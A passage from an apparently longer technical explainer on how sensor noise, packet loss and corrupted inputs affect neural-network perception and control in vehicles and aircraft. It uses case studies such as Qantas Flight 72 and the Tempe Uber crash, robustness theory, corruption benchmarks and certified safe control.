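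If the receiver cannot correct a corrupted packet, it can discard the packet and request another copy. This works well for a file download, but in a moving car the second copy may arrive too late. Error checking therefore turns most flipped bits into missing data. This is usually an improvement, because the system can identify which data are missing.

A checksum cannot detect errors that occurred before the sender computed it, so data that were already wrong will pass the check if they arrive unchanged.

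### Filling the gaps

When there is no time to resend lost data, the receiver has to fill the gap. It can insert zeros, copy the same area from the previous image, or estimate the missing values from their surroundings. In *Latent-Space Inpainting for Packet Loss Concealment in Collaborative Object Detection*, Bajić (2021) studied a system in which a camera runs the first part of a neural network and sends the intermediate values to a server. He estimated the missing values with image restoration methods, which worked well. However, if a small object lies entirely within a gap, the surroundings may contain no trace of it.

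A plausible replacement for lost image data may be more dangerous than an obvious gap, because nothing in the picture shows that part of it is a guess. *Guess and Send* (2026) compares several ways of sending video over a very poor radio link. In one street scene, the conventional format, H.264, visibly broke down, while DeepJSCC, a neural-network method, produced fairly clean backgrounds but less accurate object outlines. In an example from *LR-V2X* (2026), with 90% of packets lost, an existing gap-filling method caused the detector to miss an object that it found with the paper's own method. Both papers chose these examples to illustrate their methods, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur.

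Telling the model which data are missing should reduce the danger. If the sender numbers its packets, the receiver can identify the missing ones from gaps in the numbering and pass that information to the model with the picture.

In *ModalPatch*, Li, Ma and Li (2026) measured how much past data can help when whole inputs disappear. They trained on 850 of the 1,000 driving scenes in nuScenes, which were recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras and a lidar, and tested on the other 150. At each moment they removed the camera data with a probability of 10, 30 or 50%, and the lidar data independently with the same probability. The detector therefore receives neither input 9% of the time at the 30% setting and 25% of the time at the 50% setting.

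ModalPatch is an add-on that stores the network's internal representations of the last six frames and uses them to predict those of a missing frame. It also estimates how uncertain each part of the prediction is, and gives more uncertain parts less weight when it combines camera and lidar data. The table shows mean average precision, averaged over all object classes, first without the add-on and then with it.

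| Detector | Nothing missing | 10% missing | 30% missing | 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2% | 59.7 → 62.7% | 48.9 → 56.6% | 35.5 → 46.3% |
| BEVFusion | 68.7% | 60.7 → 63.4% | 43.3 → 50.6% | 27.7 → 31.4% |
| CMT | 70.1% | 60.5 → 68.0% | 42.9 → 58.8% | 27.2 → 44.2% |
| MEFormer | 71.5% | 62.9 → 68.7% | 45.4 → 59.0% | 27.9 → 44.1% |

Without the add-on, UniBEV was the least accurate detector on complete data but the most accurate at 30% and 50%, so choosing a detector by its accuracy on complete data would have meant choosing a less accurate one for an unreliable link. The add-on recovered more than half of the accuracy CMT lost at 30%, but less than a tenth of what BEVFusion lost at 50%.

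The test favors methods that rely on recent data. Because each removal is independent of the last, a sensor's outage at the 30% rate lasts only 1.4 frames on average, whereas a severed cable causes a lasting outage. During a long outage, ModalPatch has to predict from its own earlier predictions, so its errors can build up. For lasting failures, a detector needs to work with the remaining sensors. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that a detector trained with randomly missing sensors kept 85% of its mean average precision without camera data and 67% without lidar.

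### Qantas Flight 72

A wrong value can pass both a check on the message and a filter at the receiver, as happened in an aircraft accident that involved no machine learning. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 303 passengers and 12 crew, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. Three units supplied the flight computers with data such as speed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). One of them began to send brief wrong values, or spikes, marked as valid. Two minutes later, the flight computers suddenly pitched the aircraft nose-down, which threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members.

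The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *In-flight upset* (2011), traced most of the chain of events. Each message from the units had 32 bits, including an 8-bit label that identified the quantity, 19 bits for its value and a parity bit. The faulty unit had probably combined the value of one quantity with the label of another. The best evidence is that 88% of the spikes in Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound) had exactly the same bits as the altitude at that moment.

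The evidence that the angle of attack spikes were mislabelled altitude data is weaker, but the first spike fits this explanation. In the binary code for an altitude of 37,000 feet, the two largest bits set to 1 stand for 32,768 and 4,096 feet. Under the label for angle of attack, the same bits stand for 45° and 5.625°, which add up to 50.625°, the value on the flight recorder.

The parity check did not catch the error because the unit added the parity bit after the mix-up. The investigators found no sign that the wires had damaged the data, so the error arose in the sending unit and the link transmitted it unchanged. A CRC computed after the mix-up would also have passed. Checking for impossible values would not have stopped this spike either, because it fell within the unit's permitted range for angle of attack, −40° to 90°.

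The flight computers had a filter for such spikes. They normally used the average of units 1 and 2 and limited how fast it could change. If either unit's reading differed too much from the median of all three, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the deviation lasted more than a second, they rejected that unit. After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average once without comparing the units or limiting the change.

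On Flight 72, a first spike from unit 1 started the hold but ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. A second spike, of 50.6°, was present just as the hold ended. The computers averaged it with the 2.3° from unit 2 and acted on the result, 26°. Two functions that protect the aircraft at high angles of attack then moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10° to push the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' inputs had no effect. Airbus reproduced the recorded elevator movement by feeding this sequence into a simulation.

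The other two units worked normally throughout the flight, so the median of the three readings would have stayed close to the true angle. The filter could handle a single spike, a sudden lasting change or a steady drift in one unit, but not two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus's design reviews, safety assessment and tests had not revealed this weakness. The ATSB knew of only three occurrences of the unit's fault in 128 million hours of operation, and only this one made an aircraft pitch down. According to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold from the revised software and added other checks that the units agree.

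## How small input changes flip a classifier's answer

Whether a perturbation flips a classifier's answer depends on its direction as well as its length. In the earlier linear example with weights (3, 0, 4), two bad readings left the class unchanged, but a perturbation less than half as long would have flipped it if it had pointed straight at the decision boundary. With thousands of inputs, the difference between the worst direction and an ordinary one becomes much larger. A classifier can therefore keep its answer under visible noise and still change it after a perturbation too small to see.

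### Worst-case and random perturbations

Adding a perturbation δ to the input x changes a linear classifier's score, w·x + b, by w·δ. This change equals ‖w‖‖δ‖ times the cosine of the angle between w and δ, so a perturbation of length r moves the score most, by r‖w‖, when it points along w or directly against it.

A random perturbation of the same length r is equally likely to point in any direction. Dividing it by r gives a unit vector with d components, one for each input value. Their squares add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. We can rotate the axes so that one points along w, and the component on that axis is the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and w. The cosine's typical (root-mean-square) size is therefore 1/√d, so the random perturbation typically moves the score by r‖w‖/√d.

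A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 150,528 values, so a random perturbation has to be about √d ≈ 388 times as long as a worst-case one to move the score equally far. For a monitor with five scalar sensors, the factor is only 2.2.

### The length of sensor noise

Engineers usually state sensor noise per value. If each of an input's d values has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the squared length of the perturbation is dσ² on average, so its length is about σ√d. The table uses a σ of 1% of the range, roughly the noise of the bright pixel in the earlier camera example.

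| Input | Number of values (d) | √d | Length of the noise (σ√d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five scalar sensors | 5 | 2.2 | 0.02 |
| 32 × 32 colour image | 3,072 | 55 | 0.55 |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 388 | 3.9 |

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d inputs typically has length σ√d, but only about 1/√d of that length lies along the weight vector w, the direction that changes the score. The noise therefore typically moves the score by σ‖w‖, regardless of the number of inputs. The chance of a flip depends on the distance R from the input to the decision boundary, relative to σ. If the boundary is flat, this probability is Φ(−R/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t.

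| Distance to the boundary | Share of noisy images that flip | Average time between flips at 30 images a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 16% | 0.2 seconds |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 1.5 seconds |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 25 seconds |
| 4σ | 0.003% | 18 minutes |
| 5σ | 0.00003% | 32 hours |

These times assume that the scene does not change and that each image has fresh noise. When a 224 × 224 image is 3σ from the decision boundary, the noise vector is about 130 times as long as that distance, yet the classifier's answer flips for only one image in 740.

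### Errors that follow a pattern

The protection disappears when the errors line up with the weights. Suppose a simplified heart monitor samples an electrocardiogram 500 times a second. It averages 40 samples from the ST segment, a stretch just after the main spike of each heartbeat, and subtracts the average of 40 samples from the flat stretch before the spike. If the difference exceeds 0.1 millivolts (mV), it outputs "elevated", a possible sign of a heart attack. The patient's true difference is 0.07 mV, so the correct output is "normal".

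The weights are 1/40 for the later samples and −1/40 for the earlier ones, so w has a length of 0.22. Random noise of 0.02 mV on every sample moves the difference by about 0.0045 mV. The threshold is nearly seven standard deviations away, so the chance of a flip is about one in a hundred billion.

Now suppose the patient's breathing adds a slow wave with an amplitude of 0.1 mV, one breath every four seconds. If the two stretches are 0.2 seconds apart, the wave can rise by 0.031 mV between them, which is enough to flip the output. When it does, the wave's ℓ2 norm over the 80 samples is about 0.14 mV, less than the 0.18 mV of the harmless noise. Real monitors filter out most of this wave, but the same problem arises whenever a fault shifts many values together, as a brightness change does in a picture.

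Classifiers with few inputs have little protection even against random noise. *Real-time solar image classification* (2019) compares methods that classify each pixel in pictures of the Sun separately, using that pixel's brightness at different wavelengths. The Sun generally changes little in four minutes, so pictures taken four minutes apart should be classified almost identically. With the most stable method, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), the share of pixels that changed class rarely exceeded 10%, or about 164,000 pixels in a 1280 × 1280 picture.

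### Curved boundaries

The calculation so far assumes a flat decision boundary, which neural networks do not have. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the factor √d still holds approximately if the boundary is smooth and curves little enough. To measure curvature, they take each point on the boundary between two classes and find the largest ball that touches the boundary only there and stays on one side. The curvature is 1 divided by the smallest radius among these balls.

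For random noise, their condition is that the boundary's curvature times the distance to it must not exceed 0.2/d, where d is the number of input dimensions, and a further constant makes the limit stricter. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the boundary's smallest radius of curvature would have to be more than 750,000 times the distance to the boundary. The condition applies to each pair of neighbouring classes separately, so sharp corners where several classes meet do not violate it.

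The curvature of a real network is hard to calculate, so Fawzi and colleagues tested the theory's predictions instead. They chose m random directions and searched for the shortest perturbation, built from those directions alone, that changed the class. The theory predicts that this perturbation is √(d/m) times as long as the worst-case one. For four combinations of network and data set, with 1,000 images each, the measured length averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. The smallest m tested was d/100. The proven bounds are much wider for a single random direction, because it may run almost parallel to the boundary.

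This intermediate case is relevant to worn sensors, whose errors may combine a limited number of patterns, such as stripes and tints. If m is 1% of d, the most damaging combination need only be 10 times as long as the worst-case perturbation to flip the classifier's answer. A real fault is unlikely to produce exactly that combination, so its effect should lie between that of random noise and this limit. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to rounding errors, errors in a few values and correlated Gaussian noise.

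### From failures in noise to worst-case failures

The formula for the flip probability also works in reverse. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image and the boundary is flat, the nearest misclassified input is at a distance of

R = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. In a 32 × 32 colour image, noise of this strength has a length of 5.5, about 24 times that distance. An occasional failure under strong noise therefore implies that a far smaller perturbation would also cause a failure.

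Lowering the error rate increases the distance to the nearest error only slowly. At the same σ, reducing the error rate by a factor of ten thousand, to one in a million, doubles the distance to 0.48.

Ford and colleagues tested the relation on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest misclassified input. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The largest deviations came from a network trained on worst-case perturbations, whose nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

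A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for a boundary of any shape. If the error rate under noise is μ, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary gives the largest distance, and any other shape brings the errors closer. These distances are measured from the noisy copies rather than the clean image, which suits sensors because the classifier receives a noisy copy.

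A noise test can therefore reveal poor worst-case robustness with little computation, but passing the test does not prove good robustness. If a network classifies 1,000 noisy copies correctly, we can only conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.3%. Errors may still lie close to the image, in a region so thin that random noise would almost never land in it. In one of the paper's examples, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest "miniature poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.25, and a search found one at 0.19. A search that allowed any wrong class found the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

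Training a classifier to resist one kind of perturbation can make it less accurate under another. Ford and colleagues examined a handwritten-digit classifier that training had made robust to small worst-case perturbations. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it was 78.2% accurate, while an ordinarily trained classifier was 96.9% accurate. On CIFAR-10, similar training improved accuracy under noise but lowered it from 85.7% to 55.3% on images with very low contrast.

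Processing a noisy image can affect a classifier's answer as much as the noise itself. One ImageNet network classified 57% of very noisy pictures correctly, but only 10% after JPEG compression, although people could hardly see the difference. The formula assumes independent Gaussian noise, but in a vehicle, an image processor and a compression program may alter the noise before it reaches the classifier.

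### How often answers change

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known tests of this kind. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of the clean pictures and about 71% of those with Gaussian noise, averaged over the five levels. This average is a poor guide to the error rate with an ordinary camera, because the researchers describe the severities as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing".

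Their other benchmark, ImageNet-P, uses much weaker perturbations. For noise, its flip probability is the share of perturbed pictures that receive a different class from the clean original, whether or not the original answer was correct. The flip rate is this probability divided by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 had a flip rate of 59%. AlexNet's flip probability was 23.65%, so ResNet-50's was about 14%. For small changes in brightness, ResNet-50's flip probability was only about 3%.

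Newer types of network are less affected by noise. *HOLE* (2025) compares ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and relates every patch to all the others. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 89.5% to 63.0%, while the transformer's stayed above 89%. When 10% of the pixels turned black or white at random, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, and the transformer's fell to 62%. *Robust Onion* (2026) tested object detectors on pixelated pictures and also found transformers more robust, unless the older type of network had received extra training.

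Even the scaling of pixel values before they enter the network affects accuracy on noisy pictures. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025), three vision transformers were 1 to 25 percentage points more accurate on noisy test pictures with one common set of scaling constants than with another.

The next table compares the noise in such tests with the example camera sensor's noise. *REALIS* (2026), a data set for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures, includes Gaussian noise at five levels.

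| Case | σ in grey levels (0 to 255) | σ as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Example sensor, bright pixel | 2.6 | 1% |
| Example sensor, dim pixel after gain | 4.6 | 1.8% |
| Sensor with four times the read noise, dim pixel after gain | 9 | 3.5% |
| REALIS | 8 to 18 | 3 to 7% |
| HOLE | 25.5 | 10% |

By this comparison, the weakest noise in REALIS is realistic for a cheap camera at night, while the noise in HOLE is well beyond what a working camera should produce in ordinary use. Lower noise levels reduce accuracy far less, at least for a network trained for them. Ford and colleagues trained a separate CIFAR-10 network for each of several noise levels and tested it at that level. Accuracy was 95.5% at 1.25% noise, 94.8% at 2.5% and 90.4% at 7.5%, but only 77.5% at 15%.

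These figures come from noise added to finished images. In its tests of six models that control robots, *RawVLA* (2026) instead simulates noise in the raw sensor data, so that the image processor alters the noise as it would in a real camera. There is less evidence on driving, though strong noise was among the most harmful faults in Ceccarelli and Secci's simulator runs.

Testing on real video removes the need to choose a noise level. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) selected 3,139 frames from two video collections, along with up to ten frames before and after each (about 0.3 seconds either way). Reviewers removed neighbouring frames that looked clearly different. The researchers then counted a network as correct on a group only if it classified every frame in that group correctly.

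By this measure, the median accuracy loss was 16 percentage points on one collection and 10 on the other. The best network on the first collection fell from 84.8% to 70.2%, so about one in six of the frames it classified correctly had a similar neighbouring frame that it misclassified. Training with artificial noise or compression did not substantially reduce the loss. Sensor noise is only one possible cause of these errors, because objects also move slightly between frames and video compression alters the images.

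Taking the worst of about 20 frames also makes the result look more alarming than an average would. Shankar and colleagues discuss an earlier study that used a less strict measure and found that the best networks lost only about 3% of their accuracy over the same span. The average better shows how many frames a network gets wrong, but the worst frame matters more to a system that may act on a single answer.

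## How a wrong answer reaches a dangerous action

Few systems act on a single answer from a classifier. Several safeguards usually sit between the classifier and an action such as braking, and they can keep a wrong answer from causing harm: a filter over successive frames, a tracker, plausibility checks, a comparison with other sensors, a monitor for degraded input and a safe fallback. A wrong answer leads to an accident only if it gets past these safeguards or if one of them makes the error worse.

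### Filtering, tracking and plausibility

The simplest filter takes a majority vote over recent frames. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of frames and its errors are independent, a majority of five frames is wrong only about 0.12% of the time. The filter also delays the response to a real change in the scene, because three new frames have to arrive before the majority changes. At 30 frames a second this takes 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. The filter does not help against errors that persist, because a scratched lens or a low sun can spoil all five frames in the same way.

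A tracker links detections of the same object in successive frames, estimates the object's speed from its past positions and predicts where it will go. It can follow an object through a few frames in which the classifier misses it, but only while it keeps a record of the object. The driving program in *ADPerf* deleted its records of obstacles that had been missing for a second, and it predicted paths poorly afterwards.

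Plausibility checks reject physically impossible answers. A pedestrian who seems to move 20 metres between two frames would have to travel at more than 2,000 km/h, so one of the positions must be wrong. An error within the possible range passes, as the false angle of 50.6° did on Qantas Flight 72.

### Voting and common causes

Suppose three sensors, each with its own classifier, vote on every answer, and each of these channels is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong together is

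3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7%. If every error comes from something that affects all three channels at once, such as glare or a faulty power supply, the channels are always wrong together and the vote is wrong 5% of the time. The second and third channels then add nothing.

Real systems fall in between. In the next table, each channel is still wrong 5% of the time, but the share of those errors that have a common cause varies.

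| Share of errors with a common cause | Majority wrong, three channels | Majority wrong, five channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| One tenth | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Half | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

If one error in ten has a cause common to all channels, adding more channels cannot bring the combined error rate below 0.5%. The table also assumes that wrong channels agree. With many classes, two wrong channels may give different answers, and the lack of a majority is then a useful warning.

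Three networks trained on the same pictures may fail on the same kind of scene, even if they have separate cameras and power supplies. Using different kinds of sensor helps more, because fog that blinds a camera has much less effect on radar. But radar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. A simple vote between sensors is therefore often impossible, so vehicles usually combine the sensor data into a joint estimate.

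### Monitors and fallbacks

A degradation monitor checks whether the input is still good enough for the classifier to use. If it isn't, the system switches to a fallback, such as slowing down, stopping at the roadside or handing control to a person.

A monitor can miss a problem or raise a false alarm. If it checks 30 frames a second and raises a false alarm once in a million frames, that is one false alarm about every nine hours of driving. Braking hard for no reason can cause a collision from behind, so designers have a reason to make the system wait before it reacts. The experimental Uber car in the next example had such a delay.

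### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running an automated driving system developed by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the system's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

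The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately stationary and along the left lane |
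| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a companion document from the investigation, explains why the predictions were wrong. The system predicted an object's path from its previous positions, called its tracking history, and from a goal that depended on its class. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the tracking history.

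Each time the system reclassified the woman as she crossed the road, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her sideways movement. When her class stayed the same long enough to build a new history, the system still predicted from her assumed goal that she would move along the neighbouring lane. It did not predict that she would be in the SUV's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

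The SUV had enough time to stop. The system limited its braking to 7 m/s² and increased it by at most 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) needs about 42 metres to stop. The SUV was still about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash.

When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second and gave the operator no warning during that time. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision. In that situation, the system was designed only to sound a warning and slow the SUV gradually. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

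The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was another safeguard, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

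The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It did not blame sensor noise for the changing classes, and the system reported no sensor failure on that trip. The NTSB attributed the missing "pedestrian" class to the system's design, which made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The crash shows how software that uses the classifier's output can make a change of class dangerous, but it is not evidence that noise caused such a change. A more stable classifier might not have saved the woman, because if it had classified her as a "vehicle" throughout, the system would still have predicted that she would move along the next lane.

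After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. The NTSB reports that Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software, which classified the woman correctly and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, and the newer version included other changes, so the result does not show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed on its own.

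### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone. At the same time, it introduced a monitor to detect when the cameras' view was degraded. The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into this monitor in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility.

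By the end of the first stage, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

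Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. It also suspected that gaps in Tesla's internal data had led to under-reporting.

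On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The upgrade does not mean the agency has found the cars defective. According to Just Auto, the agency must complete this step before it can pursue a recall, and it is examining six more crashes for a possible connection.

NHTSA continued its inquiry with *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July asking Tesla for more information. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that the request has 24 parts and includes an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title proves little because the document's contents are not public. It adds that NHTSA wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert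 from red to yellow and removed its sound. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave it more time for some of them. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the case as an engineering analysis.

Tesla says publicly that cameras are sufficient. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, as arguing that vision had become so good that radar only lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, and that people also drive with their eyes. Tesla has also claimed that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Its full defence is hard to judge because, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly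 all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the earlier stage of the investigation are redacted or are Tesla's requests for redaction.

Musk's argument about radar has some merit, because a poor second sensor can make a joint estimate worse. But his argument concerns ordinary conditions, and the main reason to add a second kind of sensor is to have it when the first one fails. Photon counting, in which software reads the raw sensor data, could avoid losses in the image processor, but it cannot recover detail from a saturated pixel or light that fog or dust has blocked.

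Loss of visibility, for example from glare, may remove an object from the image, which small noise does not. If glare turns 5% of a 224 × 224 colour image from mid-grey to white, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is about 11,000 grey levels, roughly 300 times the radius of 36 that Hu and colleagues used for ImageNet. A certificate does not help here, because a classifier can give a very stable answer even for a completely white image. The monitor has to detect such images, but a monitor that uses the same cameras can fail from the same cause.

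### The smallest noise that leads to a crash

A robustness certificate covers one answer to one input, but a vehicle's controller issues commands many times a second. Each command changes the vehicle's position and therefore its next measurement, in a cycle called a closed loop. The controller may correct a wrong command at the next step, or several small errors may add up to a collision.

For a small neural network that chooses from a fixed list of actions, researchers can compute how much noise it takes to cause a failure. They build a tree whose nodes are states of the system, such as the positions of two aircraft, and whose branches are the possible actions. For each action, a verifier finds the smallest perturbation of the measurements that would make the network choose it, which is zero for the action it would choose anyway. A simulator then computes the state that each action leads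 to, and the process repeats.

The noise level of a path is the largest perturbation at any of its steps. If a path to a collision needs perturbations of 0.3%, 0.7% and 0%, its noise level is 0.7%. The search always extends the path with the lowest noise level, so the first path to reach an unsafe state is the one that needs the least noise. Noise below that level, in any pattern, cannot lead to an unsafe state from the same starting state within the same length of time. Stopping the search early still gives a valid lower limit on the noise needed.

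Researchers tried this on four simulated systems:

- a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft
- an aircraft that has to fly in formation behind another
- a cart that balances a pole
- a lunar lander

Noise under 1% of each variable's range was enough to make some controllers fail. In collision avoidance, the smallest noise that caused a failure was 0.63%, or about 2.3° for an angle. When only the measured direction of the other aircraft was wrong, an error of 5° was enough. In the formation task, the smallest noise that caused a collision was much larger, at 7.1%, or just under 100 feet.

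Noise at a single step did not cause a failure in any of the four systems. For collision avoidance and formation flying, most unsafe paths needed noise at more than three quarters of the steps. This supports the idea that one flip is rarely enough, at least in these simulations. It also makes random noise an unlikely cause, because the error changes at each step and would have to keep pushing the controller the wrong way. A sensor with a lasting bias or drift seems more dangerous, though its errors would still have to match a pattern that leads to failure.

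Ordinary testing can overestimate how much noise a controller tolerates. In one set of trials with the balancing cart, the exact search found failures at 1.6% noise. Three existing methods that look for harmful noise without a guarantee of finding it first found failures at 1.65%, 13.2% and 14.7%. An engineer who relied on either of the last two would have thought the controller tolerated at least eight times as much noise as it did.

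The tree grows quickly with the number of actions and steps, and the method has to call the verifier many times, so it suits controllers that take in a few measurements rather than camera images. It also assumes that the simulator is accurate. For the formation task, the researchers replaced smooth control with 16 possible actions. When they replayed the harmful noise on the original controller, the aircraft came close to each other but never collided.

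### From a certified error to a safe command

Engineers can certify the perception network separately instead of analysing the whole loop at once. The controller then receives a range rather than a single value, and selects a command that is safe for every value in that range.

Suppose a network estimates that the car ahead has stopped 40 metres away, and a certificate limits the error from sensor noise to 3 metres. The controller plans for 37 metres. With braking of 7 m/s² and no reaction time, the highest safe speed is 82 km/h, compared with 85 km/h for an exact distance of 40 metres. If the error limit grows to 15 metres, the controller plans for 25 metres and keeps the car safe by lowering its maximum speed to 67 km/h.

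*Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, presents a two-step method for checking that a vehicle stays safe despite input errors. The first step bounds the network's output for all input errors up to a given size, which limits how wrong the vehicle's estimated state can be. The second step computes every state the vehicle could reach with such estimates during a set time and checks that all are safe. The method assumes that the network is perfectly accurate when its input is exact. Wang, Huang and colleagues note that it also works with a known limit on the network's own error, but that such a limit is generally very hard to derive.

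A certificate can allow harmless changes of class and rule out only the dangerous ones. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, consider a car that uses camera images to judge how slippery the road is. Mistaking heavy rain for snow only makes the car slower, but mistaking it for sunshine could make it skid. They therefore define a set of safe answers for each class and use randomised smoothing to certify that the answer stays within that set. If 60% of the noisy copies of an image are classified as "heavy rain", 35% as "snow" and 5% as "sunny", allowing the confusion with snow roughly triples the certified radius.

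In a second version, the network estimates the tyres' grip as a number, and smoothing provides an interval around it. A robust controller, designed to remain stable for every value in a given interval, then sets the steering and the maximum speed. A larger perturbation requires a wider interval, and in the extreme case the car stops.

Yang and colleagues tested the second version on one dataset of simulated driving images and two of real ones. Worst-case perturbations raised a measure of the car's instability from 0 to 200 with an ordinary network, but the measure stayed at 0 with the certified interval. The permitted speed fell by only about 1%. The first version reduced instability under attack but did not eliminate it.

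These tests used deliberately chosen perturbations rather than measured sensor noise, and a mathematical model of the car's steering rather than a real vehicle. The researchers assigned a grip value to each type of weather and surface instead of measuring the grip of the roads in the pictures. The guarantee for the second version holds only if there is a known limit on how far the smoothed estimate can be from the true grip. If black ice looks like wet asphalt in the camera image, the estimate can be stable but far too high, and the controller will then allow an unsafe speed.

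## Proving stability by computing bounds on the network's output

A verifier certifies an answer by computing a lower bound on the margin over all inputs within the allowed error. A bound above zero proves that the answer is stable. Verification methods differ in how tight their bounds are and how long they take, and a network with two inputs can show why.

### A network small enough to check by hand

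Suppose a warehouse robot has two proximity sensors with readings x1 and x2 between 0 and 1. A network combines the readings in two hidden units, h1 and h2, and computes a score:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

score = h1 + h2 − 0.3

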